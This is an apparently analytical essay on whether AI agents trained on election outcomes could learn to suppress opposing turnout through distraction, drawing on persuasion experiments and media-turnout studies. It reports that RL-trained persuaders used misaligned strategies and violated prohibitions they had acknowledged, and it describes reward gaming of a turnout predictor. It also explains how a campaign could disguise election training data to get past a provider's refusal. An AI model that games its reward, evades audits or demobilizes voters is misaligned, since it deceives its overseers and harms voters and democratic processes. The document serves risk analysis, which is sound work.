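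An agent that ranks a feed, by contrast, routinely shows people entertainment and varies the mix of content from person to person. Distracting someone is therefore an ordinary action for it, and the remaining question is whether its reward reflects the effect of that distraction.

Wei and colleagues subtracted points for every misaligned strategy that the auditing model detected. With no other preparation, this cut the average number of such strategies by 55% to 57%, but the models also improved much less at persuasion. Such a penalty depends on a list of misaligned strategies and an auditor that checks messages for them. If it discourages invented evidence, an agent with other options has more reason to use one that the list omits, such as a distracting but harmless video, which would pass the audit every time.

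### Rewarding every turn

Election results are a poor training signal because they arrive late, and Liu and colleagues faced a smaller version of this problem. Their AI agent tries to persuade a simulated listener about health care, money, work, education or personal relationships, and the listener ends by agreeing, agreeing on one condition, refusing or remaining undecided. When they scored only the end of the conversation, all four of the agent's attempts at a scenario often finished the same way. The agent learns by comparing attempts, so it could learn nothing from identical results, and these became more common as training went on.

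To fix this, the researchers also rewarded the agent for changing the listener's beliefs during the conversation. After each of the agent's replies, the software makes a temporary copy of the conversation and asks the listener three yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent understands the listener's worries and whether the listener is more open to the proposal than before. The change in the answers becomes the agent's reward for that turn. When this was combined with a reward for the final decision, listeners fully agreed in 52.5% of conversations, compared with 35.8% for the best version without the per-turn reward. But with twice the weight on the per-turn reward, full agreement never rose above 30%, because the agent made listeners more receptive without getting them to commit.

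In this experiment, an undecided listener is the closest equivalent to a voter who stays home. The final decision was worth 3 points for full agreement, 1 for conditional agreement, −1 for no decision and −3 for refusal. Stalling a listener about to refuse would therefore have gained the agent two points, much as keeping an opponent home helps a candidate. Training did not lead the agent to stall in this way. With the per-turn reward, only 17.5% of conversations ended undecided, against 39.2% for the best version without it, while refusals were more common, at 9.2% against about 4%. Moving an undecided listener to full agreement gained four points, and such listeners were evidently easier to win over than one would expect from a real election.

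Per-turn rewards for belief would mostly work against distraction, since people engrossed in a football match are not becoming more open to Adams. But if the campaign rewards minutes of attention at each turn, it trains the skill that distraction needs. The agent then only has to learn from the later, weaker election signal when to use that skill and on whom.

### Simulated voters who can stay home

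In *ElecTwit* (Bao, 2026), two candidates and 16 voters, all language models, argue on a simulated Twitter. At the end of each simulated day, the voters can pick a candidate or abstain. They must pick one when the campaign ends, although a few models abstained anyway. A separate model labelled the messages with 25 persuasion techniques, and "Distraction" was among the five most common labels. The label describes how a message tries to persuade, not its effect on turnout. The models received no training on the results, and everyone saw the same feed, so a candidate could not have sent entertainment to only one side.

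Something like attention crowding happened there by accident. Some voters began demanding "ink", apparently meaning signed policy documents, and the demand grew until most messages were about it. The topic was still related to the election, and one slogan was "no ink, no vote".

*Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* comes closer to measuring turnout. Its roughly 20,000 simulated citizens report how likely they are to vote, from 0 to 4, whenever they log in. A message naming the people they follow who plan to vote had a direct effect of about 3.9 percentage points on turnout. The equivalent effect was 0.39 points in the real Facebook experiment that the simulation was modelled on. The researchers point out that the simulated citizens saw the messages for a month instead of a day and faced no real-world distractions or competing demands.

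That second difference matters a lot here, because citizens with nothing else to do can't be too busy to vote. They also don't have to travel to a polling station. On election day, each citizen gets a reminder of their last stated likelihood and must answer with a one or a zero. A distraction could work only before then, by pushing election posts out of the five-post feed. The replacements might not be very distracting, since even a post filed under history in the published example includes the message that every voice matters.

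Training an agent in this simulation would also be slow. One campaign took about 30 hours on 128 processor cores, so if each campaign produced a single reward, a hundred rewards in succession would take four months. Simulating voters is becoming more practical, however. *General Decision Models* (2026) describes simulations of about 330,000 US voters, using models that make this scale feasible. *PoliticalSim* (2026) covers lower-house elections in seven countries, and in its hypothetical elections, voters vote again after learning the totals.

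### How simulated voters mislead

Simulated voters are useful for training only if they stay home for the same reasons people do, and models' estimates of who votes differ widely. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) had four models estimate the probability that each survey respondent had voted. GPT-4.1-nano gave a probability of zero to 61% of respondents, GPT-4o mini to fewer than 3%, and the larger GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to none.

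The Facebook simulation also uses GPT-4.1-nano, and it assigns more capable models to citizens with more education and more demanding jobs. Its prompts are different, so the same zeros may not appear. But if they did, an agent trained on turnout in that simulation could learn what stops a small language model from voting, and its owners might mistake this for a finding about people with less education.

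The political lean of simulated electorates is unreliable too. The simulated voters in *General Decision Models* overstated Kamala Harris's share of the 2024 vote by two to six points on average. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) found that the more detail a language model added to its invented voters, the further left they moved, until every US state voted Democratic. By contrast, *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation* (2026) reports a conservative bias in its South Korean general election simulations and mentions a higher abstention rate as one possible cause.

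For an agent learning distraction in simulation, the most misleading error may be exaggerated differences between groups. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) reviews findings that simulated respondents vary too little and that simulated votes can overstate differences by gender, ethnicity, age and education. These errors make opponents easier to pick out than they are in a real electorate. If leakage were 0.2 in training but 0.4 in the field, the success rate that distraction needs in an even race would rise from 3.3% to 10% at equal cost. A strategy that won in simulation could then waste the campaign's money.

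A simulation could equally make distraction look useless when it isn't, if its voters never get tired, bored or absorbed in anything. Measuring how far chatbots move real voters requires randomized experiments, but a simulation can at least let its citizens stay home and give them activities that compete with voting.

### Could election results teach distraction?

An agent that ran a real feed and learned from real turnout would get its signal weeks after the choices that produced it, and most of the variation in turnout would have nothing to do with the agent. This would be less of an obstacle if the campaign had official records of who voted, because each person in the feed would then provide a separate result. The agent could compare people who happened to get more entertainment with similar people who got less.

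At 60% turnout, individual voting is noisy, so detecting a small effect takes a large sample. Suppose distraction costs a tenth as much as persuasion and has to keep home 0.33% of the people it reaches. The comparison needs about 176,000 people in each group for that effect to be twice its standard error, a common minimum for telling an effect from chance. An effect of 3.3% needs only about 1,800. With far smaller groups, chance would push the training in the wrong direction nearly as often as in the right one. If a campaign reaches a few million people and the mix of content varies more or less at random, the agent could learn even the small effect from one election.

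Without individual records, the prospects are much worse. If distraction adds 0.2 percentage points to a candidate's vote share, and everything else moves results by about three points from race to race, reaching the same standard takes around 1,800 races with distraction and 1,800 without. That is more than eight complete elections to the US House of Representatives, or over sixteen years.

A campaign in a hurry could avoid the wait by training the agent on predicted turnout, based on what people say about their plans or how they behave online. But the prediction can be wrong. If the predictor has learned that people who read little political news seldom vote, the agent can improve its score by getting Baker's supporters to read less news, even if reading less has no effect on whether they vote. In that case, the agent would learn to distract people because the predictor relied on a correlation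 that wasn't causal.

### Reaching the idea by reasoning

A capable language model might not need this feedback. Textbooks cover the calculus of voting and the history of parties that paid opponents to stay home. A model given a vote-share target and control over a feed could work out that its share rises when opponents stay home, that people with something better to do are less likely to vote, and that it decides what they watch. No experiment described here tests whether a model would put these steps together, so this remains an inference. The trained persuaders had between four and fourteen billion parameters, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what much larger models could plan. Wei and colleagues cite a test of a larger model, Claude Opus 5, which used misaligned tactics on suppliers to get better prices in Vending-Bench 2.

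Reasoning could also make it easier for training to reinforce a rare behaviour. Trial and error alone has to produce the behaviour by chance many times, whereas a model that reasons can propose it directly. Rejection fine-tuning, as El and Zou used it, trains the model on the reasoning behind a winning speech as well as on the speech. In a similar set-up with real turnout in the score, one attempt in a thousand might begin with a plan to keep Baker's voters busy. If that attempt scored well, training would reinforce the plan.

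A model that can work out the strategy may also recognize it as voter suppression and refuse, and an auditor may catch it in a written plan, but it would be unwise to rely on either. When Wei and colleagues listed the forbidden strategies in the prompt, the untrained models used 6% and 14% fewer misaligned strategies, but reinforcement learning soon wore away this benefit. The models recognized the prohibitions in their written reasoning but still violated them in their arguments.

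Companies that sell access to models can refuse to train them for elections. When El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o mini on their election task, OpenAI rejected the job as unsafe, but it accepted their tasks about selling products and winning likes on social media. A campaign that wanted an agent to hold people's attention on election day could submit training data that looked just like the data for the social media task and mentioned no candidate.

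## Randomized experiments on voters

Unlike simulated electorates, experiments on people can measure how many voters a conversation converts, how many supporters a reminder brings out, and how turnout changes when people's media diet changes. Researchers have measured AI persuasion many times in the past two years but have rarely checked its effect on turnout. None of the experiments described here gave people extra entertainment before an election and then counted who voted.

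### Do hostile chatbots put people off voting?

An agent could demobilize opponents as a side effect of ordinary argument. A chatbot that spends six minutes criticizing Baker might fail to win a Baker supporter over to Adams but leave that person less inclined to vote. Training on vote share would then reward the agent for discouraging Baker's supporters from voting.

In a study of the 2024 US presidential election, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had 2,306 people talk with a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Participants rated how likely they were to vote, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. When the chatbot favoured their own candidate, Harris supporters' ratings rose by an average of 2.4 points and Trump supporters' by 2.6. When it favoured the opponent, the ratings rose by an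 average of 0.2 and 0.4 points, neither distinguishable from zero. The 95% confidence intervals for these two changes (the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well) exclude a fall of more than about 0.7 points.

So these chatbots seem to have encouraged their own side to vote without discouraging the other, which counts against incidental demobilization. But everyone had just spent several minutes talking about the election, and that alone may make people more eager to vote. Without a comparison group that talked about something else, we can't tell whether the opposing side's chatbot cancelled out an increase that would otherwise have happened.

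For Canada's 2025 federal election, the researchers compared people who talked with a chatbot on their own side with people who talked with a hostile one. Supporters of Mark Carney were 0.5 points more likely to vote after talking with the friendly chatbot, and supporters of Pierre Poilievre were 1.6 points more likely, but neither difference was significant. In Poland's presidential election the same year, supporters of Rafał Trzaskowski were 4.4 points more likely to vote after talking with the friendly chatbot than with the hostile one. This difference disappeared when the chatbot did not personalize its arguments. Supporters of his rival, Karol Nawrocki, were 2.0 points less likely to vote after talking with the friendly chatbot, but the difference was not significant.

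Ratings can differ between two chatbots because the friendly one raised them or because the hostile one lowered them. In Poland, the friendly chatbot accounted for at least some of the difference, since ratings rose by 8.3 points among Trzaskowski supporters who started below 100 and talked with it. But the American figures are better evidence of how opponents react, because they compare each group before and after the conversation.

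### What six minutes of argument leaves untested

A conversation about the election holds the person's attention on the race, so it is close to the opposite of a distraction. Lin and colleagues also gave the chatbots different instructions for supporters and opponents. The chatbots may have left opponents' turnout plans alone because they were focused on changing those voters' preferences.

Right after the conversation, when nothing else was competing for their time, the participants also rated their chances of voting. Someone can honestly answer 100 and still miss the vote because they are watching a penalty shoot-out. A referee of the manuscript, then titled *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, pointed out that the researchers had not measured actual turnout.

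What people report about voting can be far from the official record. Gerber, Karlan and Bergan (2009), in *Does the Media Matter?*, surveyed people in one Virginia county after the 2005 election for governor, and 73% claimed to have voted. Official records for a larger group from the same study put turnout at 57%. (People who answer surveys may also vote more, so exaggeration need not explain the whole gap.)

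Many participants in the American experiment had already given the highest possible rating before the conversation, so their ratings could not rise. The median starting rating among Trump supporters was 100, and a friendly chatbot had little effect on people who started there. Among people who started lower, ratings were four to five points higher after talking to a friendly chatbot than after talking to a hostile one.

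An experiment can still lower the answers of people at the top of the scale, but it can also weaken their motivation to vote without changing their answers. If someone's surplus from voting shrinks from an hour of spare time to ten minutes, they will probably still answer 100, although a good film could now keep them at home. People who are certain to vote are also the wrong group for studying distraction.

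### How many votes a conversation wins

Press accounts of this research usually report changes on a preference scale. The American Enterprise Institute's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, for example, reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the average effect of traditional political advertisements. These points can't be read as a number of votes, because someone who moves from 100 to 96 still votes for Trump.

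Lin and colleagues also asked what people would do if the election were held that day. After the conversation, the share who would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points with the pro-Harris chatbot, and the share who would vote for Trump rose by 1.4 points with the pro-Trump one. That is one or two more intended votes per hundred conversations, including those of supporters who had not planned to vote. The 1% persuasion rate in the earlier break-even example was therefore about right for two well-known candidates.

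In Canada the gains were larger, at 5.0 points for Carney and 7.2 for Poilievre. Poilievre's gain fell to 2.5 points when the researchers told the chatbot to avoid facts and evidence. If an agent can convert five people per hundred conversations, distraction has to work five times as well as in that example to be as effective.

Current models can also persuade better than professional canvassers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with 19 canvassers from a British firm, who had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations. The canvassers moved attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and the AI moved them 5.9 points further. Models also rarely refuse this work. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes an August 2025 experiment in which four leading models argued about immigration or the minimum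 wage as instructed in every conversation.

### Persuasion that nobody asked for

All these participants had agreed to a political conversation. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg and others found that long conversations full of information were the most persuasive. But they wrote that it was unclear whether people would keep up such conversations outside a survey, partly because of "competing demands on attention".

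Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion in more ordinary use. They recruited 3,160 people from lists of registered voters and assigned them to different versions of a chatbot they had built, for eight weeks. One version looked for natural openings to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them finished with one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

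That one open conversation changed support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points in the intended direction. Eight weeks of covert persuasion changed it by 1 point, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7. The researchers had chosen basic income because they expected opinions on it to be easy to change, so neither figure applies directly to candidates.

The covert chatbot had few openings to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten participants never encountered the argument, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. A brief mention in a conversation about something else also had little effect. Participants with the most predicted openings had more than twice as many conversations in which the chatbot tried to persuade them as those with the fewest, but they were no more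 persuaded.

Only about 0.7% of the conversations on this platform concerned the 2026 midterm elections. An assistant trying to persuade voters would have been limited to those conversations, while one trying to distract them could have suggested a series to watch or a game to play in many of the others.

The participants with the covert chatbot rated it as more biased than the control group did, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A good suggestion for the evening would probably not have that effect. But this experiment measured opinions, not turnout, so it did not test whether such a suggestion would keep anyone from voting.

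### The price of a persuaded voter

The cost of persuading voters also depends on how hard it is to get them to listen. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports two survey experiments with more than 10,000 participants. Chatbots changed views about as much as a video of a teacher or real campaign advertisements. For example, support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition rose by about 13 percentage points after either the chatbot or the teacher's video. Five weeks later, a little over half of the chatbot's effect on a broader index of immigration views remained.

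Chen and colleagues then included the cost of reaching voters and estimated that chatbots would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaign methods. (The journal version gives $48 to $75, according to *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026).) Traditional methods remained much easier to use on a large scale, because few voters seek out a conversation with a campaign's chatbot.

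In an even race with a leakage of 0.2, keeping one person home is worth 0.3 conversions. The prices above suggest that distraction would then compete with the chatbots if it cost less than about $14 to $22 per person kept home, and with traditional methods if it cost less than $30. If one viewer in a thousand stays home because of a clip, each showing would have to cost less than about 1.4 to 2.2 cents to beat a chatbot.

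The comparison somewhat favors persuasion, because the people in these experiments changed their views on a policy, and getting someone to switch candidates probably costs more. The experiments used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are well behind the best models of late 2026, but a better model would not remove the cost of getting voters to talk to it.

### Changing minds and changing behaviour

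Experiments that measure opinions can be a poor guide to what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies in which AI models talked with 14,779 British adults about real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and entered a name and email address. The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other.

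The methods that changed the most minds did not collect the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first study, the correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing was only 0.05. In the second study, a strategy built on facts about the issue was among the best for changing opinions, but it raised signing by 16.2 points, the least of the eight strategies. Helping people plan when and how to act raised signing by 21.2 points, and a mixture of all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

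Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who did. Lin and colleagues found a similar split in the United States, where preferences changed mainly among opponents and the likelihood of voting changed mainly among supporters.

None of these conversations tried to stop anyone from signing, and signing takes a minute on a device the person is already holding. Voting can take much longer and happens later, so a distraction has more time to work. Gerber and colleagues give average effects of contact on turnout from earlier field experiments, which the table lists beside the results for persuasion.

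| Contact | Result | Effect in percentage points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for Harris or Trump | Would vote for that candidate | 2.1 or 1.4 | Lin and colleagues |
| Chatbot for Carney or Poilievre | Would vote for that candidate | 5.0 or 7.2 | Lin and colleagues |
| One open conversation on basic income | Opinion on the payment | 21 | Velez and colleagues |
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | Opinion on the payment | 1 | Velez and colleagues |
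| Conversation about a petition | Signs it | 12.8 or 19.7 | Hackenburg and colleagues |
| Visit from a canvasser | Votes | about 8 | Gerber and colleagues |
| Call from a volunteer | Votes | 2.5 | Gerber and colleagues |
| Several pieces of campaign mail | Votes | about 1 | Gerber and colleagues |
| Call from a commercial firm | Votes | about 0.5 | Gerber and colleagues |

In an even race, getting one more supporter to vote is worth half as much as a conversion. If canvassers visit only Adams's supporters, eight extra voters per hundred visits are worth as much as four conversions, or about twice what the Harris chatbot achieved per hundred conversations. A visit costs far more than a clip, though, and cheap contact such as commercial calls and mail can have very little effect on turnout even when its whole purpose is to get people to vote. A clip that has nothing to do with voting may well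 have a smaller effect.

### Chatbots that inform voters

In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher tested a chatbot that gave voters information without taking sides. It answered questions about California's November 2024 ballot propositions using the official voter guide, which the control group read directly. Chatbot users answered more of the harder questions correctly and spent 80% longer looking into questions of their own.

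After the election, they were 0.7 percentage points less likely than the guide's readers to report voting on their proposition, and 2.3 points less likely to report voting for president. With 901 people answering, the 95% intervals are about −5.2 to 3.8 points and −5.8 to 1.2 points, respectively. These results are compatible with no effect, but also with a fall in turnout large enough to decide many elections. More than a third of the original participants had dropped out by then. Because both groups received political information, the comparison cannot show what happens when people receive less of it.

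*A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) describes a similar experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. Those who used the chatbot reported stronger intentions to vote, but people who intend to vote don't always do so. None of these chatbot trials measured turnout using official voting records.

### Five weeks without Facebook

The closest controlled test of attention crowding removed a source of distraction. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. They paid a randomly chosen 27% to stay off it for the six weeks before the US presidential election. The rest received a smaller payment to stay off for only the first week, so the two groups differed for about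 five weeks. Over those five weeks, the larger payment cut the number of days people used the platform by about 83%.

Leaving these platforms hardly changed turnout, which should have risen if they had been crowding out politics and fallen if they had mainly been informing people and reminding them to vote. For both platforms, the 95% confidence interval rules out effects on reported turnout larger than about 1.6 percentage points in either direction. Official voting records also showed an effect close to zero.

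The Americans who left Facebook did become worse at telling real news events from invented ones, by about 0.1 standard deviations. For comparison, college graduates scored 0.54 standard deviations higher than other participants. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* reports a similar loss of news knowledge from an experiment during the 2022 French presidential election. The Americans also took part less in politics, mostly because they posted less about it and signed fewer online petitions. These changes did not keep a noticeable number of them from voting, which is evidence against the idea that a small loss of information over a few weeks reduces turnout.

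The experiment is still very different from the agent's strategy. An agent that runs a feed would leave people on the platform and replace political content with football. Deactivating Facebook removed both political news and entertainment, so two opposite effects on turnout could have cancelled out. It also freed up the 43 minutes a day that the control group spent in the Facebook app. About a quarter of that time went to other social media and news apps, mostly social media.

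An effect was also harder to find in the 2020 election because political news was almost impossible to avoid and many Americans voted early or by post. Attention crowding might matter more in a quiet local election with a single day of voting.

The interval is narrow enough to make some versions of the strategy look implausible. The effect of removing a whole platform for five weeks, whether positive or negative, was less than half the 3.3% that distraction needs to break even in the main example. But the experiment was too small to detect an effect of 0.33%, which is enough for a cheap distraction to break even. Detecting that would take 176,000 people in the deactivation group, and the Facebook part of the experiment had about 5,400.

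An average can also hide different effects on the two sides. Allcott and colleagues scored each participant 1 for a Trump vote, −1 for a Biden vote and 0 for anything else, including abstention. Leaving Facebook lowered the average score by 0.026, just short of the significance threshold they had set in advance. The drop could mean that 1.3% of participants switched from Trump to Biden, or that 2.6% stayed home instead of voting for Trump, but the second explanation would require a larger fall in turnout than the interval allows.

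A third possibility is that 1.3 in a hundred stayed home instead of voting for Trump while another 1.3 turned out for Biden. Overall turnout would stay the same, and the score would fall by the same 0.026. Nothing here suggests this happened, but it shows how demobilization on one side can leave total turnout unchanged if the other side mobilizes.

### Adding politics instead of removing it

Another way to test attention crowding is to give people more political information and see whether turnout rises. Gerber and colleagues did this with newspapers in Virginia. About a month before the 2005 election, they took households that subscribed to neither the *Washington Post* nor the *Washington Times* and gave some of them one of the papers free for ten weeks. Official records showed that turnout was 0.3 percentage points higher in the households that received a paper than in those that did not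 (95% interval about −2.8 to 3.4). A year later, the difference was 2.8 points (−0.3 to 5.9).

The later result is hard to interpret because the free subscriptions had ended long before, although about 17% of the *Post* group had gone on to subscribe. Most of the papers may also have gone unread. Only seven more people in every hundred reported reading a newspaper at least several times a week, so even a strong effect on readers would be small when averaged over the whole group. The papers did not improve people's answers to questions about the news either.

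The newspapers may have changed votes, however. Among people who reported voting, those who had received either paper were 9.3 points more likely to have chosen the Democrat (interval about 2 to 17), and the conservative *Times* seemed to help him almost as much as the liberal *Post*. Again, a change in media use showed up more clearly in vote choice than in turnout, although the sample and the change were both small.

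Facebook has run a much larger experiment, with a much smaller dose. During the 2010 US congressional elections, researchers randomized messages encouraging 61 million users to vote, and they matched about 6 million of them to public records. The messages directly led about 60,000 more people to vote, and another 280,000 through close friends, according to *Social influence and political mobilization*, a follow-up to this work. Averaged over all 61 million, the direct effect is about 0.1 percentage points. (The designers of the simulation in the previous section took a higher figure, 0.39 points, from the same experiment.) With the friends included, the total is nearly 0.6 points.

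The same numbers give a rough idea of what an agent could do by leaving a reminder out. Suppose a feed shows the reminder to Adams's supporters but shows a million of Baker's supporters last night's goals instead. On these averages, Baker would lose about 1,000 votes directly, and perhaps 5,600 in total once the effect on friends is counted. The loss would come from the missing reminder, so the goals would not have to be entertaining. It could decide a close race, but would be far too small for any of Baker's supporters to notice.

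## What happened to turnout when television and the internet arrived

Five weeks without Facebook is a short test for an effect that may build up over years. The spread of television and broadband allows a longer test, because both reached some places well before others, often for reasons unrelated to politics. Economists have treated these delays as natural experiments, comparing voting in places that got the new medium early with voting in similar places that got it later.

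### Television in American counties

American television stations could broadcast commercially from July 1941, but within a year the government banned the construction of new ones to save materials for the war. Regulators then stopped issuing licences from September 1948 to April 1952 because neighbouring stations were interfering with each other. As a result, some cities had television more than ten years before others. It spread quickly once it arrived, and by 1960, 87% of American households had a set.

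Gentzkow, in *Television and Voter Turnout* (2006), used these delays to estimate television's effect on turnout. The largest and richest cities got television first, and their turnout might have fallen anyway. But a station's signal carried for roughly 100 miles, so farming counties near a big city got television early too. Newton County in Indiana, which had 27 people per square mile, received Chicago's stations. Gentzkow could compare such counties with similar ones that happened to lie farther from a city. He measured turnout as votes for Congress divided by the number of eligible voters, in about 3,000 counties from 1940 onwards.

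From 1946, when television sets began to spread, turnout in the counties that got television early fell relative to the others. With controls for population, income and earlier turnout, this relative decline largely stopped after 1952, when the other counties began to get television. A general trend in the cities would not explain that timing. Each year of television lowered turnout by about 0.2 percentage points, or about two points per decade, in off-year elections, when Americans elect Congress but not a president. In presidential years the estimate was a third as large and not statistically distinguishable from zero.

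The total effect is less certain. Gentzkow's preferred model implies that by 1970 television had cut turnout outside the South by 3.1 points in presidential years and by 5.6 points in off-years, about half of the decline since the 1950s. Other reasonable models give off-year estimates from 4.1 to 9.5 points, and he advises a great deal of caution about all these estimates.

### What people stopped reading and hearing

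Early television offered little news. Until 1963, the evening news on NBC and CBS lasted 15 minutes, and local stations usually scheduled half an hour, of which 20 minutes went to sport and weather. Radio networks carried about seven times as much regular news as television networks did in the early 1950s. People who switched to television therefore got less political information.

A national survey from 1952 shows how much they switched. People in counties with television were about 11 percentage points less likely to have read about the campaign in a newspaper, and 28 points less likely to have heard about it on the radio. Among those who planned to vote, people in television counties were also 25 points less likely to be able to name a candidate for the House of Representatives. There was no such gap for senators or governors before the election, although one for senators appeared in interviews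 afterwards. (This evidence is weaker than the county comparison, because it comes from a single year and the two groups may have differed in other ways.)

A television station that reaches many congressional districts cannot cover each House race in much detail. If lost information explains the fall in turnout, the fall should be larger where stations reach more districts. Gentzkow found this pattern in off-year elections, where about six extra districts made television's effect on turnout 18% larger, but not in presidential ones. However, people's knowledge of the candidates did not vary with the number of districts in the same way, so the evidence for this explanation is incomplete.

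The effect also depended on who lived in the county. Gentzkow estimated how strongly each county's turnout responded to close races, as a rough guide to how many residents were on the verge of not voting. Television lowered turnout by about 60% more where that response was one standard deviation stronger. The calculus of voting would predict this, since people who only slightly prefer voting to staying home are the most easily kept from voting.

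This evidence suggests that an agent would have difficulty lowering turnout by distracting people with clips. By 1950, the average household with a television watched it for four and a half hours a day. Ten years of viewing at about that rate reduced turnout in off-year elections by about two votes per 100 eligible people, or one lost vote for every several hundred thousand hours of viewing. This average is a crude guide, because an hour on election day may matter far more than an hour three years earlier. But Gentzkow studied the first arrival of television because one more station would probably have changed people's viewing too little to measure. An agent that adds a few good clips to what people can already watch on their phones in 2026 would probably have a similarly small effect on viewing.

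### Three new media in Norway

Public television, commercial cable and broadband arrived in Norway one after another and had different effects on turnout. If entertainment reduced turnout simply by taking up time, all three should have reduced it.

Public television came first, in the 1960s and 1970s, and reached some municipalities earlier than others, mostly because of mountains and distance. Sørensen's *The Impact of State Television on Voter Turnout* (2016) combined the arrival dates with four decades of voting records and found a modest but statistically significant rise in turnout. The state broadcaster immediately became a major source of political information, and people became more interested in politics.

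Norway liberalized broadcasting in 1981, and commercial cable spread from place to place over the following years. Ellingsen and Hernæs (2018), in *The impact of commercial television on turnout and public policy*, found that turnout in municipal elections fell as more households got cable. People came across less political information in the media, and the drop was steepest among those with less schooling, who watched more cable television on average.

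Broadband followed between 2000 and 2008, under a government programme to bring it to the whole country. Ellingsen, Hærnes and Skorge (2024), in *Does High-speed Internet Erode Voter Turnout?*, compared 399 municipalities as their coverage grew at different rates. In their preferred model, going from no coverage to complete coverage raised turnout in local elections by 1.3 percentage points. Across five models the estimate ranged from 0.1 to 1.7 points, and two of the five estimates were not distinguishable from zero. The study is therefore better evidence against a large fall in turnout than for a rise.

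Norwegians seem to have added the internet to the media they already used. Average time online rose from 19 minutes a day in 2000 to 60 in 2007, while time spent on television showed no trend and newspaper and radio use declined only gradually. More people had used the internet for news and facts than for entertainment. Ellingsen and colleagues warn that the effect may be negative in countries where public broadcasters are weak or absent.

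Television raised turnout in Norway when it brought political news into the home, and lowered it when it let people avoid that news. Other media fit the same pattern. Gentzkow cites work by Strömberg in which radio raised turnout in elections for governor during the 1930s, possibly because people can listen to it while reading a newspaper. He also cites George and Waldfogel, who studied American cities where the *New York Times* gained many readers. Educated people there read less local news, and their turnout fell in off-year elections but not in presidential ones. Even a serious newspaper can apparently lower turnout if it replaces one that covers the race.

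An agent that runs a feed may therefore change turnout very little just by adding entertainment. A clip of last night's goals leaves the viewer as informed as before if it replaces a cat video, but it might affect turnout if it replaces the week's only item about the race between Adams and Baker. So an agent that learned from results would be rewarded mainly for leaving out election news.

### Broadband and the length of a telephone wire

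German broadband allows an unusually clean comparison. Early connections ran over copper telephone wires, and the signal became too weak if the wire between a home and its exchange was longer than about 4,200 metres. West German planners had placed the exchanges in the 1960s wherever they could get land and buildings, because the length of the wire made no difference to a phone call. Decades later, some villages could easily get broadband while their neighbours on the same exchange could not.

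Falck, Gold and Heblich (2014), in *E-lections*, compared 3,333 such municipalities, all fairly small. Making broadband available to every household lowered turnout by about 3.6 percentage points. The drop was 3.4 points in a second comparison, which used only municipalities beyond the limit, some of which engineers could reconnect to a nearer exchange. In the 1990s, before anyone had broadband, turnout had changed at the same rate in the places that could later get it and those that could not.

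Falck and colleagues also report that turnout among people exposed to the internet fell by 8.3 points. That figure compares these people in the mid-2000s with everyone in the late 1990s, so it includes a decline that was happening with or without broadband. Under the researchers' assumptions, the turnout gap between people with and without access was about 3.6 points.

In East Germany, the accident was that the telephone company had laid modern optical fibre in some areas after reunification, and this fibre proved incompatible with the broadband technology that became standard. The estimated effect of broadband on turnout there is close to zero, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 9, which is too wide to show whether broadband raised or lowered turnout.

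In Germany, broadband displaced television but did not reduce newspaper sales. Germans get most of their national news from television and their local news from local papers, so turnout should have fallen mainly in federal and state elections. It fell by 4.3 points in those elections in the main sample, while the 2.0-point fall in local elections was not distinguishable from zero. The American pattern was the reverse, with television displacing local news and turnout falling in local races, but in both countries the explanation is that people lost a source of news about the elections where turnout fell.

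The other possible route is that entertainment takes up the time people need to vote. In a 2008 German survey, having broadband at home was associated with about 80 more minutes of entertainment on Sundays, when Germans normally vote. The estimate is significant only at the 10% level, and it covers Sundays in general rather than election days. If people missed elections only because they were busy on Sundays, turnout should have fallen as much in local elections as in national ones. The estimate for local turnout is too imprecise to rule out an equal fall, so the two routes remain hard to separate.

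### Rain in England, distance in Italy

*Internet and Politics* (Gavazza, Nardotto and Valletti, 2019) examines local elections in England from 2006 to 2010, using counts of broadband subscribers in each ward. It compares wards by rainfall, because rain damages telephone equipment and makes broadband more expensive to provide. Wards with more rain in the previous year had fewer subscribers. After a separate adjustment for rain on election day, each extra percentage point of households with broadband lowered turnout among registered voters by about 0.21 percentage points.

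The direction of the English finding is more credible than its size. Taken literally, the estimate means that going from no broadband to universal broadband cuts turnout by 21 points, which is hard to believe when average turnout was only 43%. Rain shifted take-up by only a few points, so there is no reason to extend the estimate that far. A simpler comparison that ignores rain gives an effect about a sixth as large, although Gavazza and colleagues have good reasons to think it too small. They also ran their method on elections from 1996 to 2000, before broadband could have mattered. As they had hoped, the result was not distinguishable from zero, but it was very imprecise and about 70% as large as the main estimate.

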